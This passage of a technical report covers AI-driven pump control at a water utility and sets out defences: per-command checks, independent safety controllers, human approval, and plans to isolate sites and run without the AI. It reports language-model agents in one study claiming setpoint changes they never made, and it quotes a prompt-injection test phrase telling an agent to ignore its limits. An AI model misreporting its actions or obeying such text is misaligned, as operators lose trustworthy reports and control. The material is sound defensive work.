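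Researchers have made QKD work over 830 km in the field with a more complicated method, but long routes normally use trusted relays. A relay makes one key with each neighbour, decrypts what arrives and encrypts it again for the next stretch, so anyone who controls the relay can read the keys. This can matter to a small utility even within one town. If the fibre runs from one pumping station to the next along a main road, each station becomes a relay for those beyond it, and the keys for station 12 pass through 11 roadside cabinets.

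The alternative is a separate fibre to each station. The Purdue link used four devices, with a sender at one end, a receiver at the other and a key server at each. Twelve such links would need 48 devices, unless some of the central ones could be shared. Stations that communicate over a cellular network could not use QKD.

### Trials in power grids

Power companies are better placed than waterworks to use QKD, because many own fibre along their lines. *Quantum Technologies and Edge Devices in Electrical Grids* (2026) describes a 3.4 km QKD link between a distribution centre and a substation, and a trial that protected the control of small generators on a live grid. *Power Network SCADA Quantum Communications* (2026) reports that Denmark's grid has carried quantum keys through fibre inside the overhead earth wire, between the Frøslev converter station and a substation on Funen. It also mentions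 a 2019 demonstration in Chattanooga, Tennessee, that used a trusted relay to join two kinds of QKD.

These trials show that the equipment can work in a substation. They are weak evidence that it makes a grid safer, because quantum keys don't help if the control centre gives valid keys to an intruder. It is also unclear whether the technology is fast enough for grids, where protective commands often have to arrive within milliseconds or tens of milliseconds. *Dynamic-Key-Aware Co-Simulation Framework for Next Generation of SCADA Systems* (2025) finds no test platform that combines the power system, the data network and quantum key generation.

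Very little QKD seems to have moved beyond trials. Technopolis' *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), commissioned by the UK's science department and based on 38 interviews, identified no uses beyond research, testbeds and pilots. Only six interviewees were end users, and the countries the report lists do not include China, which has the largest network. The finding therefore applies better to Europe than to the whole world.

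### Attacks on the devices and the fibre

The security proof for BB84 covers an ideal sender and an ideal detector. Real lasers sometimes emit two photons instead of one, and an attacker could keep the extra photon. Manufacturers counter this with decoy states, which are extra pulses of varying brightness that reveal this kind of attack. Researchers have also used carefully chosen light to make commercial detectors register what an attacker wanted, without the errors that eavesdropping normally causes.

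Some QKD protocols don't require trusting the detector, and one has worked over 404 km of fibre in a laboratory. Protocols that don't require trusting the quantum hardware at either end have worked only over a few metres. For now, buyers depend on the manufacturer to have found the hardware's flaws. Standards for testing QKD products are recent, and Alotaibi and colleagues know of no combined QKD and post-quantum product that has passed evaluation of both parts.

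Stopping the key supply takes far less skill. An attacker who reaches the cable can cut it, or just bend it or let in stray light until the error rate is too high. Operators who see the errors cannot easily tell sabotage from a bad splice.

A reserve of stored keys lets the system keep encrypting signals while the fibre is down. At 54 km, the Purdue system generated about 320 kilobits of key a second, and encrypting all 2,000 signals with a one-time pad used 64 kilobits a second. Each hour of normal running therefore stored enough key for about four hours without the fibre. With AES, a modest reserve would last far longer. A reserve does not solve the problem of an attacker who can dig up the cable every week.

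### Why the agencies advise against it

The NSA lists five limitations of QKD in *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* and does not recommend it for national security systems until they are overcome. The agency first published this position in 2020. Renner and Wolf, physicists at ETH Zurich, answered each point.

| NSA's objection | Renner and Wolf's reply | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot authenticate the sender, and post-quantum cryptography gives the same secrecy more cheaply | Every method needs a prior secret or a trusted third party, and QKD's secrecy has a proof | The need for other authentication remains |
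| It needs special equipment that is hard to patch | The cost is a real problem today, but all cryptography runs on hardware that can have flaws | Dozens of devices and 12 fibres |
| Relays add cost and insider risk | True until quantum repeaters, which never hold the key, replace them | Avoidable only with a fibre to each station |
| Real devices fall short of the theory and are hard to validate | True today, and designs that need not trust the devices offer a long-term answer | Two technicians cannot test this |
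| It is easier to block | True of single links, but a large network could send keys another way | Pumps return to their old schedule |

Renner and Wolf accept most of the NSA's objections as a description of current equipment. They disagree with the NSA partly about how the technology will improve. They tie the improvements to milestones such as working quantum repeaters but give no dates, so a utility choosing a gateway for 2027 can't wait for them.

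QKD's advocates have a stronger case when they argue that its secrecy doesn't depend on a mathematical problem staying hard. The inventors of RSA calculated that factoring a 200-digit number would take billions of years, but researchers factored a 250-digit one in 2020. SIKE, an alternate candidate in the US search for post-quantum standards, was broken in 2022 by a calculation on a single processor core.

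The NCSC's August 2025 paper is firmer than the NSA's. The NCSC will not support QKD for government or military use. It advises other sectors not to rely on QKD alone for their keys, and will not count a QKD system as evidence of security when assessors check how an organisation protects data in transit. It also warns that combining quantum and conventional equipment adds complexity, which tends to enlarge the attack surface.

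Elsewhere in Europe, the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies put post-quantum cryptography first but allow QKD alongside it, according to Alotaibi and colleagues. The US Department of War went further in 2026 and ruled out QKD in its systems for confidentiality, authentication and key distribution, as *Quantum Machine Learning Protection of Military Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) reports.

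HEQA Security, which sells QKD equipment, argues in *Why the NIST & NSA's Stance on Quantum Cryptography is Wrong* that anyone in the world can attack an algorithm, whereas an attack on QKD requires physical access. That is a fair point for a link between two guarded data centres, but it is weak when one end is a pumping station secured by a padlock. The company also writes that the world outside the US has essentially settled on QKD, which is hard to reconcile with the positions of the five European agencies.

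The manufacturers have better evidence on whether QKD needs dedicated fibre. TelecomTV's *NEC, Toshiba claim quantum security 'world first'* describes a demonstration in which the two companies sent their different QKD signals through the same stretch of an optical network. NEC expects this to let phone companies offer QKD without laying new fibre. But a small utility would then be buying a service from a carrier and would have to trust any relay sites the carrier used.

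### The NEC and IBM Japan demonstration

On 17 November 2026, NEC and IBM Japan announced a system that combines QKD with post-quantum cryptography, according to Mynavi News' *NECと日本IBM、QKDとPQCを組み合わせた量子安全通信技術を実証* (2026). Between July and September they connected NEC's QKD equipment to an IBM proxy, a machine that sits in front of existing software and handles its encryption. The proxy combined a secret from the QKD link with one from ML-KEM-768, so an attacker would need both secrets to read the traffic. The existing software needed no significant changes.

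Each end proved its identity with certificates signed using ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the lattice-based signature standard. NEC (2026) says the companies did not evaluate QKD as a replacement for those certificates or as a separate fallback channel. They tested TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, and are aiming at banks and data centres. In October 2026, Toshiba announced an HPE firewall that uses both kinds of key in an IPsec tunnel, which is closer to what the utility needs. Both announcements come from companies with products to sell, and they mainly show that the parts work together.

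### Whether the lattice results change the choice

ML-KEM and ML-DSA remain safe to use after the lattice attack of November 2026, but their long-term security is less certain. *Rigorous Security Proofs for Practical Quantum Key Distribution* (2026), a thesis written before that result, argues that QKD adds diversity, which protects against unforeseen advances. AI systems that find new attacks strengthen this argument. If someone broke ML-KEM in 2035, traffic recorded from a link like NEC's would stay secret.

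On a command link, QKD protects against a failure of lattice cryptography only if the link's authentication uses something other than lattices. If the link relied on ML-DSA certificates and ML-DSA failed, an attacker could forge the certificates at both ends and run a separate QKD session with each side. The attacker could then send commands that the pumps would obey, even though the fibre was working normally.

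Pre-shared keys are unaffected by the new attack because they don't rely on public-key mathematics, and the utility's plan already requires them. The hash-based signature standard SLH-DSA is also unaffected, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*. Its signatures are large, nearly 30 kilobytes each in one of the strongest versions, but a tunnel that stays open for weeks needs them only when it starts.

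The cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers recommended hybrids built on different mathematics and a wider range of public-key standards, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. One candidate for agreeing on keys is HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices. NIST chose it in 2025 but has not finished the standard. An HQC exchange at the highest strength takes about 22 kilobytes, which even a cellular link can carry.

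Toshiba itself has used pre-shared secrets where fibre doesn't reach. TelecomTV's *Toshiba goes transatlantic with quantum-safe connectivity* reports that, in a demonstration between the UK and Canada, the company and its partner Quantum Bridge joined two distant QKD networks using secrets placed at each end beforehand. The water utility's hand-carried keys are a simpler version of the same idea. QKD would be worth pricing if the utility owned fibre to a site and regularly sent that site data that must stay secret for decades.

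## Checking commands on arrival and disconnecting in an incident

An intruder on the AI model's server at the invented utility can send setpoints to all 12 pumping stations, and the gateways will seal each one correctly. Someone who feeds the model a false tank level, or takes over the computer an operator uses to change setpoints, can do the same. Even a perfect tunnel would deliver these commands, so the utility has to check what each command would do, at the pump or close to it, and be able to run the pumps without the AI.

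### Checks on each command

The message format is the easiest thing to check. The NCSC advises operators to write a schema, a fixed description of a valid message, and to admit only messages that match it at boundaries such as the one in front of a PLC. The utility's schema could have a station number, a pump speed in whole per cent, the time of issue and an expiry time five minutes later. The expiry time guards against delayed commands, which a tunnel can let through. The schema should have no free-text field, because encoded data can be hidden in one.

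Many old controllers use Modbus, a simple industrial protocol whose messages have no timestamp field. The station's gateway therefore has to check the time of each command itself and pass on an ordinary Modbus command that writes one value to one address. It should drop everything else, including attempts to reprogram the controller.

The limits in a range check need to come from the plumbing. Suppose every station has the same pump, which can hold up a 50-metre column of water at full speed, and a tank 30 metres above it. The height is proportional to the square of the speed, so at 70 per cent the pump reaches 50 × 0.7² = 24.5 metres and uses electricity without delivering any water. To fill the tank, it must run faster than √(30/50), or about 77 per cent of full speed. The utility therefore allows either 0 or 80 to 95 per cent, and reserves full speed for a person at the station, for example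 during a fire.

The rate of change matters because moving water has momentum. When a pump stops abruptly, the pressure change in the pipe equals the water's density times the speed of the pressure wave times the change in the water's speed. For water moving at 1 metre a second and a wave at 1,000 metres a second, that is 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1 million pascals, or about 10 bar, which can burst an old main. The controller should therefore start and stop the pump gradually regardless of the command, and accept a change of at most 5 percentage points every 15 minutes while the pump runs.

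In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) put a fuller set of checks between language-model agents and a real air-handling plant that dries air for a test chamber. Their software checks whether the agent may change a given setpoint, whether the value is in range, and whether a person has changed anything recently. It also limits the size of each step, the total change per hour and over the whole run, and how often the agent can make changes. It then writes the value, reads it back and records the result. At the utility, the check for recent human changes would keep the model from undoing what a technician has just done.

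### A valid message for full speed at all 12 stations

On a busy evening, all 12 pumps are running at 90 per cent of full speed. Each delivers 120 cubic metres an hour, exactly what its district uses. Each would deliver about 52 cubic metres an hour at 80 per cent, 144 at 95 per cent and 166 at full speed. The treatment works can supply 1,600 cubic metres an hour. The table shows what happens to three correctly authenticated sets of commands.

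| Check | 100% at all 12 stations | 95% at all 12 stations | 80% at station 7 all evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Range: 0 or 80–95% | Refused | Passes | Passes |
| Step: 5 points per 15 minutes | Refused | Passes | Passes, in two steps |
| Total flow: 1,600 cubic metres an hour | Refused, at about 1,990 | Refused, at about 1,730 | Passes |

The range check alone stops the first message. If the utility had copied a range of 0 to 100 per cent from the pump's manual, the step limit would still refuse the jump from 90, but an attacker could reach full speed half an hour later in two steps.

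If all 12 stations are set to 95 per cent, each station's checks still pass, because its controller receives only its own setpoint. Together, though, the pumps would draw more than the treatment works can supply and eventually empty its storage. The check on total flow therefore has to run at the works, on a separate machine between the model's server and the central gateway. An intruder who controls the gateway can get around that machine, so the works' storage tank also needs a device that slows the pumps when the water is low.

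The third command passes every check. At 80 per cent, station 7 delivers about 44 per cent of what its district uses. If the tank's level would fall half a metre an hour with the pump off, it now falls about 28 centimetres an hour. From 2.4 metres at 5 pm, it reaches its lower limit of 1 metre at about 10 pm. The same command would be sensible if the model predicted that demand would drop at 6 pm, so no rule about single commands can distinguish the two cases. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) make the same point in *OperAItor* about their simulated chemical plant, where limits on setpoints do not guarantee that the process stays safe afterwards.

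The utility can catch this command by watching its effect. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of monitoring for actions that unfold slowly, by comparing the predicted course with the actual one. The prediction should come from a separate program, because the model itself may be compromised. The program can calculate how fast the level is changing by dividing the flow in minus the flow out by the area of the tank. Within the first hour, it would show the level heading for 1 metre by 10 pm, which leaves staff about four hours to act.

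Some bad commands would trigger no alarm. For example, a compromised model could schedule all pumping for when electricity is most expensive while keeping every tank within its limits. The utility would not discover this until it received its electricity bill.

### Independent safety controllers

An independent safety controller watches for one dangerous condition and acts directly on the equipment, whatever the setpoint. At a station, it could be two float switches in the tank, wired to the pump over their own cable so that an attacker on the network cannot change either one. The upper float cuts the pump's power before the tank overflows. The lower one starts the pump at 95 per cent, which would refill station 7's tank at about 10 centimetres an hour on that evening.

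The simulated plant in the study by Vyas and Mercangöz has 11 such safety functions, six of which can also stop the plant. The AI agents cannot override the functions or change their thresholds. The functions work from the true state of the process, while the ordinary controllers work from measurements that may be wrong, so a faulty sensor cannot affect both. A real plant needs separate sensors to achieve that independence. It also has to maintain its equipment, because a safety function's command to open a valve fully has no effect if the valve has jammed.

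Stopping is usually the safe choice in a chemical plant, but a waterworks that stops for long leaves a town without water, so the lower float starts the pump.

### How well checks have worked with AI agents

Joo and Kim report that in 14 live runs at the air-handling plant, the agents sent 61 commands to the checking software, which refused 25. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the total permitted change and one made too large a change in a single step. The agents still reached their target in 12 of the runs. Not every refusal stopped a bad command. Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's written knowledge recommends adjusting along with the one the agents were allowed to use. The researchers had not told the agents which setpoint they could change.

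Vyas and Mercangöz compared ways of checking a language model's actions in 20 fault scenarios. Without any agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. When a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, ran the plant unchecked, there were 13 stops. Checking its actions against fixed rules reduced this to 7, while using a second language model as judge resulted in 15. With three other models, the checked versions had 5 to 8 stops. These figures come from one hypothetical plant whose clock stopped while the agent was deciding, and the gap between 13 and 15 could be chance. They suggest that a second AI model is a poor final safeguard when the first one is weak.

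Fixed rules also hold up better against prompt injection. *APEXA* (2026) describes an AI agent that moves motors at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source. Before any motor command, ordinary server code runs five checks on position, speed and duration. One test attack used a prompt with instructions to ignore all limits and move to position 999. That wording might change a model's output, but it has no effect on a program that compares two numbers.

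### Human approval

A person cannot usefully approve all 1,152 setpoints a day, so the utility would ask for approval only when something is unusual. But suppose one command in 10,000 is harmful, and the checks flag every harmful command and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Staff would see 11 or 12 false alarms a day and a real one about every nine days, a ratio of about 100 to 1. Many people would soon approve everything. CISA warns that false alarms tire and distract operators.

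To make approval more meaningful, the utility should show the tank level from a second sensor on the screen beside the proposed setpoint. If nobody answers within 10 minutes, the pump should return to its old schedule, because there may be nobody to ask at 3 am. A supervisor can also occasionally insert a harmful test command, with a block further along to stop it if someone approves it.

The approver should not rely on the AI's account of what it has done. In at least 4 of the 14 live runs that Joo and Kim describe, the agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one run, an agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while it reported five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back. The invented utility's scheduler produces only numbers, but if a language-model agent replaced it, staff should check the log of actual commands.

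### Separation of duties

Under the NCSC's principle of separation of duties, no single person or system controls every part of a critical function. At the utility, the model proposes setpoints, a second machine checks the total flow, and the controllers hold the limits. The model's account cannot change those limits. Doing so requires both technicians and a cable plugged in at the station, so an intruder who has taken over an operator's computer cannot raise the maximum speed and then send the bad command.

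The log should be on a separate machine. CISA wants the AI to have its own identity in the log, distinct from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the model, a technician or an intruder with the technician's password changed a pump's speed.

### Encryption against inspection

Encryption hides a command's contents from every device between the two ends of the tunnel. A firewall there has to decrypt commands to inspect them, so the NCSC wants any device that does this to be fully trusted.

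The conflict is mild at the invented utility because the commands are readable at both ends. The central gateway encrypts the commands after the total-flow check, and the station's gateway decrypts them before the other checks. A monitoring device can also receive a copy of the readable traffic through a one-way link, so it can raise an alarm but cannot alter a command.

The conflict becomes serious if the utility buys pump controllers with built-in encryption and encrypts commands all the way from the model's server to those controllers. The machine that checks total flow then can't read the commands. Giving it the keys would let it check the flow, but would also let it forge any command.

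A better arrangement is for the server to sign each command without encrypting it, and for the gateways to encrypt the signed command while it crosses the phone company's network. The checking machine can then read and block commands, but if it changed one, the controller would reject the signature. Leaving encryption to the gateways also follows the Australian Signals Directorate's advice never to rely on encryption built into OT devices over a carrier's link, and to use a dedicated device instead.

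### Three ways to isolate a site

Staff may still have to disconnect if a check fails or they no longer trust the machines that do the checking. The NCSC sets out three strategies for disconnecting in its eighth principle for OT connections.

| Strategy | Where it fits | At the utility | What the utility loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the whole site | Networks with few internal divisions | Unplug the carrier lines, the weather and tariff feed and the dashboard | All outside data and the readings from the stations |
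| Isolate one service | Networks that keep services well apart | Switch off the command tunnel only | The AI's savings |
| Isolate the site but keep hardware-enforced flows | Sites with data diodes | Unplug everything except the outward diode | The same as whole-site isolation, except that logs and charts still get out |

A utility can isolate a whole site by pulling cables or changing firewall rules. The NCSC accepts the firewall method only on a secure, up-to-date device. Pulling the cables is safer in an incident, since an attacker who controls the firewall can change the rules back.

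Isolating one service does the least damage and is the right response when the model misbehaves and nothing else looks wrong. It works only if the services are actually separate, which is another reason for the command link to have its own accounts.

Under the third strategy, the security contractor stays informed because the outward diode can stay connected, as it physically cannot carry anything back. The NCSC would also allow some inward flows to continue, with extra checks that the values are in the expected range. The utility has no reason to keep its weather feed open, since the pumps don't need forecasts when the AI is off.

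When the utility cuts the carrier lines, it also loses the tank levels from 12 stations, and someone has to drive round to check them. The NCSC allows exemptions for data whose loss would create unsafe conditions, provided that technical controls such as diodes protect it. A diode at each of the two or three stations with the smallest tanks would let the level readings out and block incoming traffic.

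A separate plan for each station would not be enough, because all 12 have the same model of gateway and one flaw could affect them all. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating in stages, with triggers that the operator decides in advance. In its example, an electricity company first blocks remote workers, then remote access from its own premises, then every link to the office network. After that it cuts the less important links to other control networks, and finally everything. The utility has already removed most of these connections, so its plan could have only three stages:

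1. Attacks on other water utilities lead it to unplug the weather feed.
2. An unexplained login, or a refused command that nobody can account for, leads it to switch off the command tunnel.
3. A pump controller whose code differs from the saved copy leads to isolation of the whole site and manual operation of that pump.

Written triggers for disconnecting save time because staff do not have to argue about whether the evidence is strong enough. The plan should be on paper, since the computer that stores it may be one of the machines they disconnect.

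### Running without the AI

CISA wants every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back to ordinary automation or manual operation. It also wants operators to set thresholds for falling back, and to write into their safety and incident plans how to bypass or replace the AI. The utility could fall back to the old pumping schedule in its controllers, or to a technician operating the switch at the station.

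These thresholds would suit the utility, which should adjust them after a few months of experience:

- No valid setpoint arrives for 30 minutes, which is two intervals.
- The checks refuse three commands in an hour.
- The demand forecast is wrong by more than 20 per cent for an hour.
- The two level sensors in a tank differ by more than 20 centimetres.
- A tank comes within 30 centimetres of either limit.

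Falling back should be automatic, but a person should have to return control to the AI. Otherwise a pump could switch back and forth every few minutes as a reading hovers around the threshold. The safety functions in Vyas and Mercangöz's plant work this way. One stops the reactor's heating at 348 kelvin and stays in force until the temperature is below 345 and someone resets it.

The bypass must also work when an attacker controls the AI's server, so it cannot be a button in the AI's own software. Each station could have a switch with three positions (AI, schedule and manual) that physically disconnects the command link in the last two. A switch at the treatment works could cut the link to all 12 stations.

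Staff should test the old schedule against recent demand once a year. If a district's demand has grown since an engineer last revised the schedule, switching to it could drain the district's tank even without an attack. Staff also need to practice running equipment without AI, because CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to do so.

### Disconnections in practice

Plymouth, Minnesota, a city of about 80,000, disconnected its water controls during the July 2026 attacks. CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) reports that 14 wastewater pumping stations went offline at about 12:30 am on Monday 27 July, and that two water towers stopped sending pressure readings. The city cut its systems off from outside networks and ran everything by hand. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that the city had its communications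 back by Tuesday afternoon. Water quality and supply were not affected.

The city had labour costs from the incident, but CCX Media does not give a figure. The public works director described the response as "all hands on deck", and crews were still making manual checks a week later. The director said wastewater could have backed up into basements without a quick response.

Braham, Minnesota, had only the water in its tower until workers restarted the pump. The City of Maple Plain (2026), also in Minnesota, said its staff kept water and wastewater running with procedures they had already prepared. US officials said some utilities in several states switched to manual operation and issued boil-water notices (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). A small British power plant was shut for four days after an attack that became public in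 August. The government has not disclosed whether the attackers reached the controls or the plant disconnected as a precaution, according to ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses*.

A German utility, Stadtwerke Landsberg, isolated its internal networks and cut its internet connections after attackers encrypted its office computers on 1 September 2026. The power stayed on, but TD World's *Cyberattack on German Public Utility Highlights Broader Resiliency Landscape* (2026) reports that the attack disabled the utility's email and direct landlines. An isolation plan that begins with a phone call to the office could fail if an attack has already disabled the phones.

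These cases are weak evidence that disconnecting stops an attack, because in Plymouth the attackers had already done their damage. None of these accounts mentions an AI controlling the equipment, so they also don't show how well staff would cope after several years of letting a model choose the setpoints.

### A drill with pass criteria

The utility can measure its readiness once a year. It should choose a mild week, fill the tanks beforehand and keep a technician within reach of the stations. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating all vital systems together, because testing only some of them may miss a dependency.

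| Test | What staff do | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect | One technician cuts the command link and all outside links, using the paper plan and no office phone | Last link down within 15 minutes of the order |
| Run without the AI | Run on the old schedule for 72 hours, with two stations on manual for four of them | Every tank within its limits throughout |
| Prove that no path remains | Inspect routing tables, test connections in both directions and trace the cables | No connection succeeds and nobody finds an unexplained route or cable |
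| Lose the command link | Pull it at all 12 stations at once, while the model keeps running | Every pump on its schedule within 30 minutes, with an alarm for each |
| Reconnect | Follow the steps below | No mismatched controller code, and two people sign |

The 15-minute limit matches the model's interval, so at most one more set of 12 commands can get through after the order to disconnect. Staff should time the decision to disconnect separately, because it may take longer than the disconnection itself.

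Three days on the old schedule cover three full cycles of demand, but the target for vital systems is three months. CISA similarly tells operators to plan for weeks to months of isolation, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. Money is unlikely to prevent a longer drill. If each pump draws 15 kilowatts around the clock and electricity costs 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, the utility spends about $520 a day on pumping. An AI that cuts this by 10 per cent saves about $52 a day, so going without it would cost roughly $160 for the three-day drill and about $4,700 for three months.

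Manual operation is much harder to sustain. If a visit takes 20 minutes including the drive, one round of the stations takes four hours. Two rounds a day for 90 days take 720 hours, about 70 per cent of the two technicians' combined working time. The utility should therefore protect the old schedule in the controllers above almost everything else, and arrange in advance to borrow staff from a neighbouring utility.

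The four hours on manual also test whether a technician can get to a station in time. With the pump off, the tank at 2.4 metres reaches its lower limit in 2.8 hours during the evening peak, so a station that takes three hours to reach at night fails the drill even if everything else works.

To confirm that no path remains, staff should try to connect to every port from an office computer, the carrier's network and inside the plant. A device can ignore a ping, the usual test message, and still accept a login. The Australian Signals Directorate wants these tests to continue throughout the isolation, with an alert if any connection succeeds, because someone may plug a cable back in to send a report. Monitoring traffic also helps detect such reconnections.

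Reconnecting carries its own danger, since a link restored too early can let an intruder back in. After a real incident, staff should rebuild any machine they suspect from clean copies before they start on these steps:

1. Compare the code on all 12 controllers with the saved copies, using the computer reserved for that job.
2. Update the scanning computer, then bring in the software updates that the isolated machines missed.
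3. Correct the clocks. If a gateway's clock has drifted by more than five minutes, it will reject valid setpoints as expired or accept old ones.
4. Replace the keys on any gateway that an intruder may have reached, and check that no certificate has expired.
5. Let the model run for a day without control of the pumps, and compare its 1,152 proposals with what the old schedule did.
6. Reconnect one station, watch it for a day, and then reconnect the others once two people agree.
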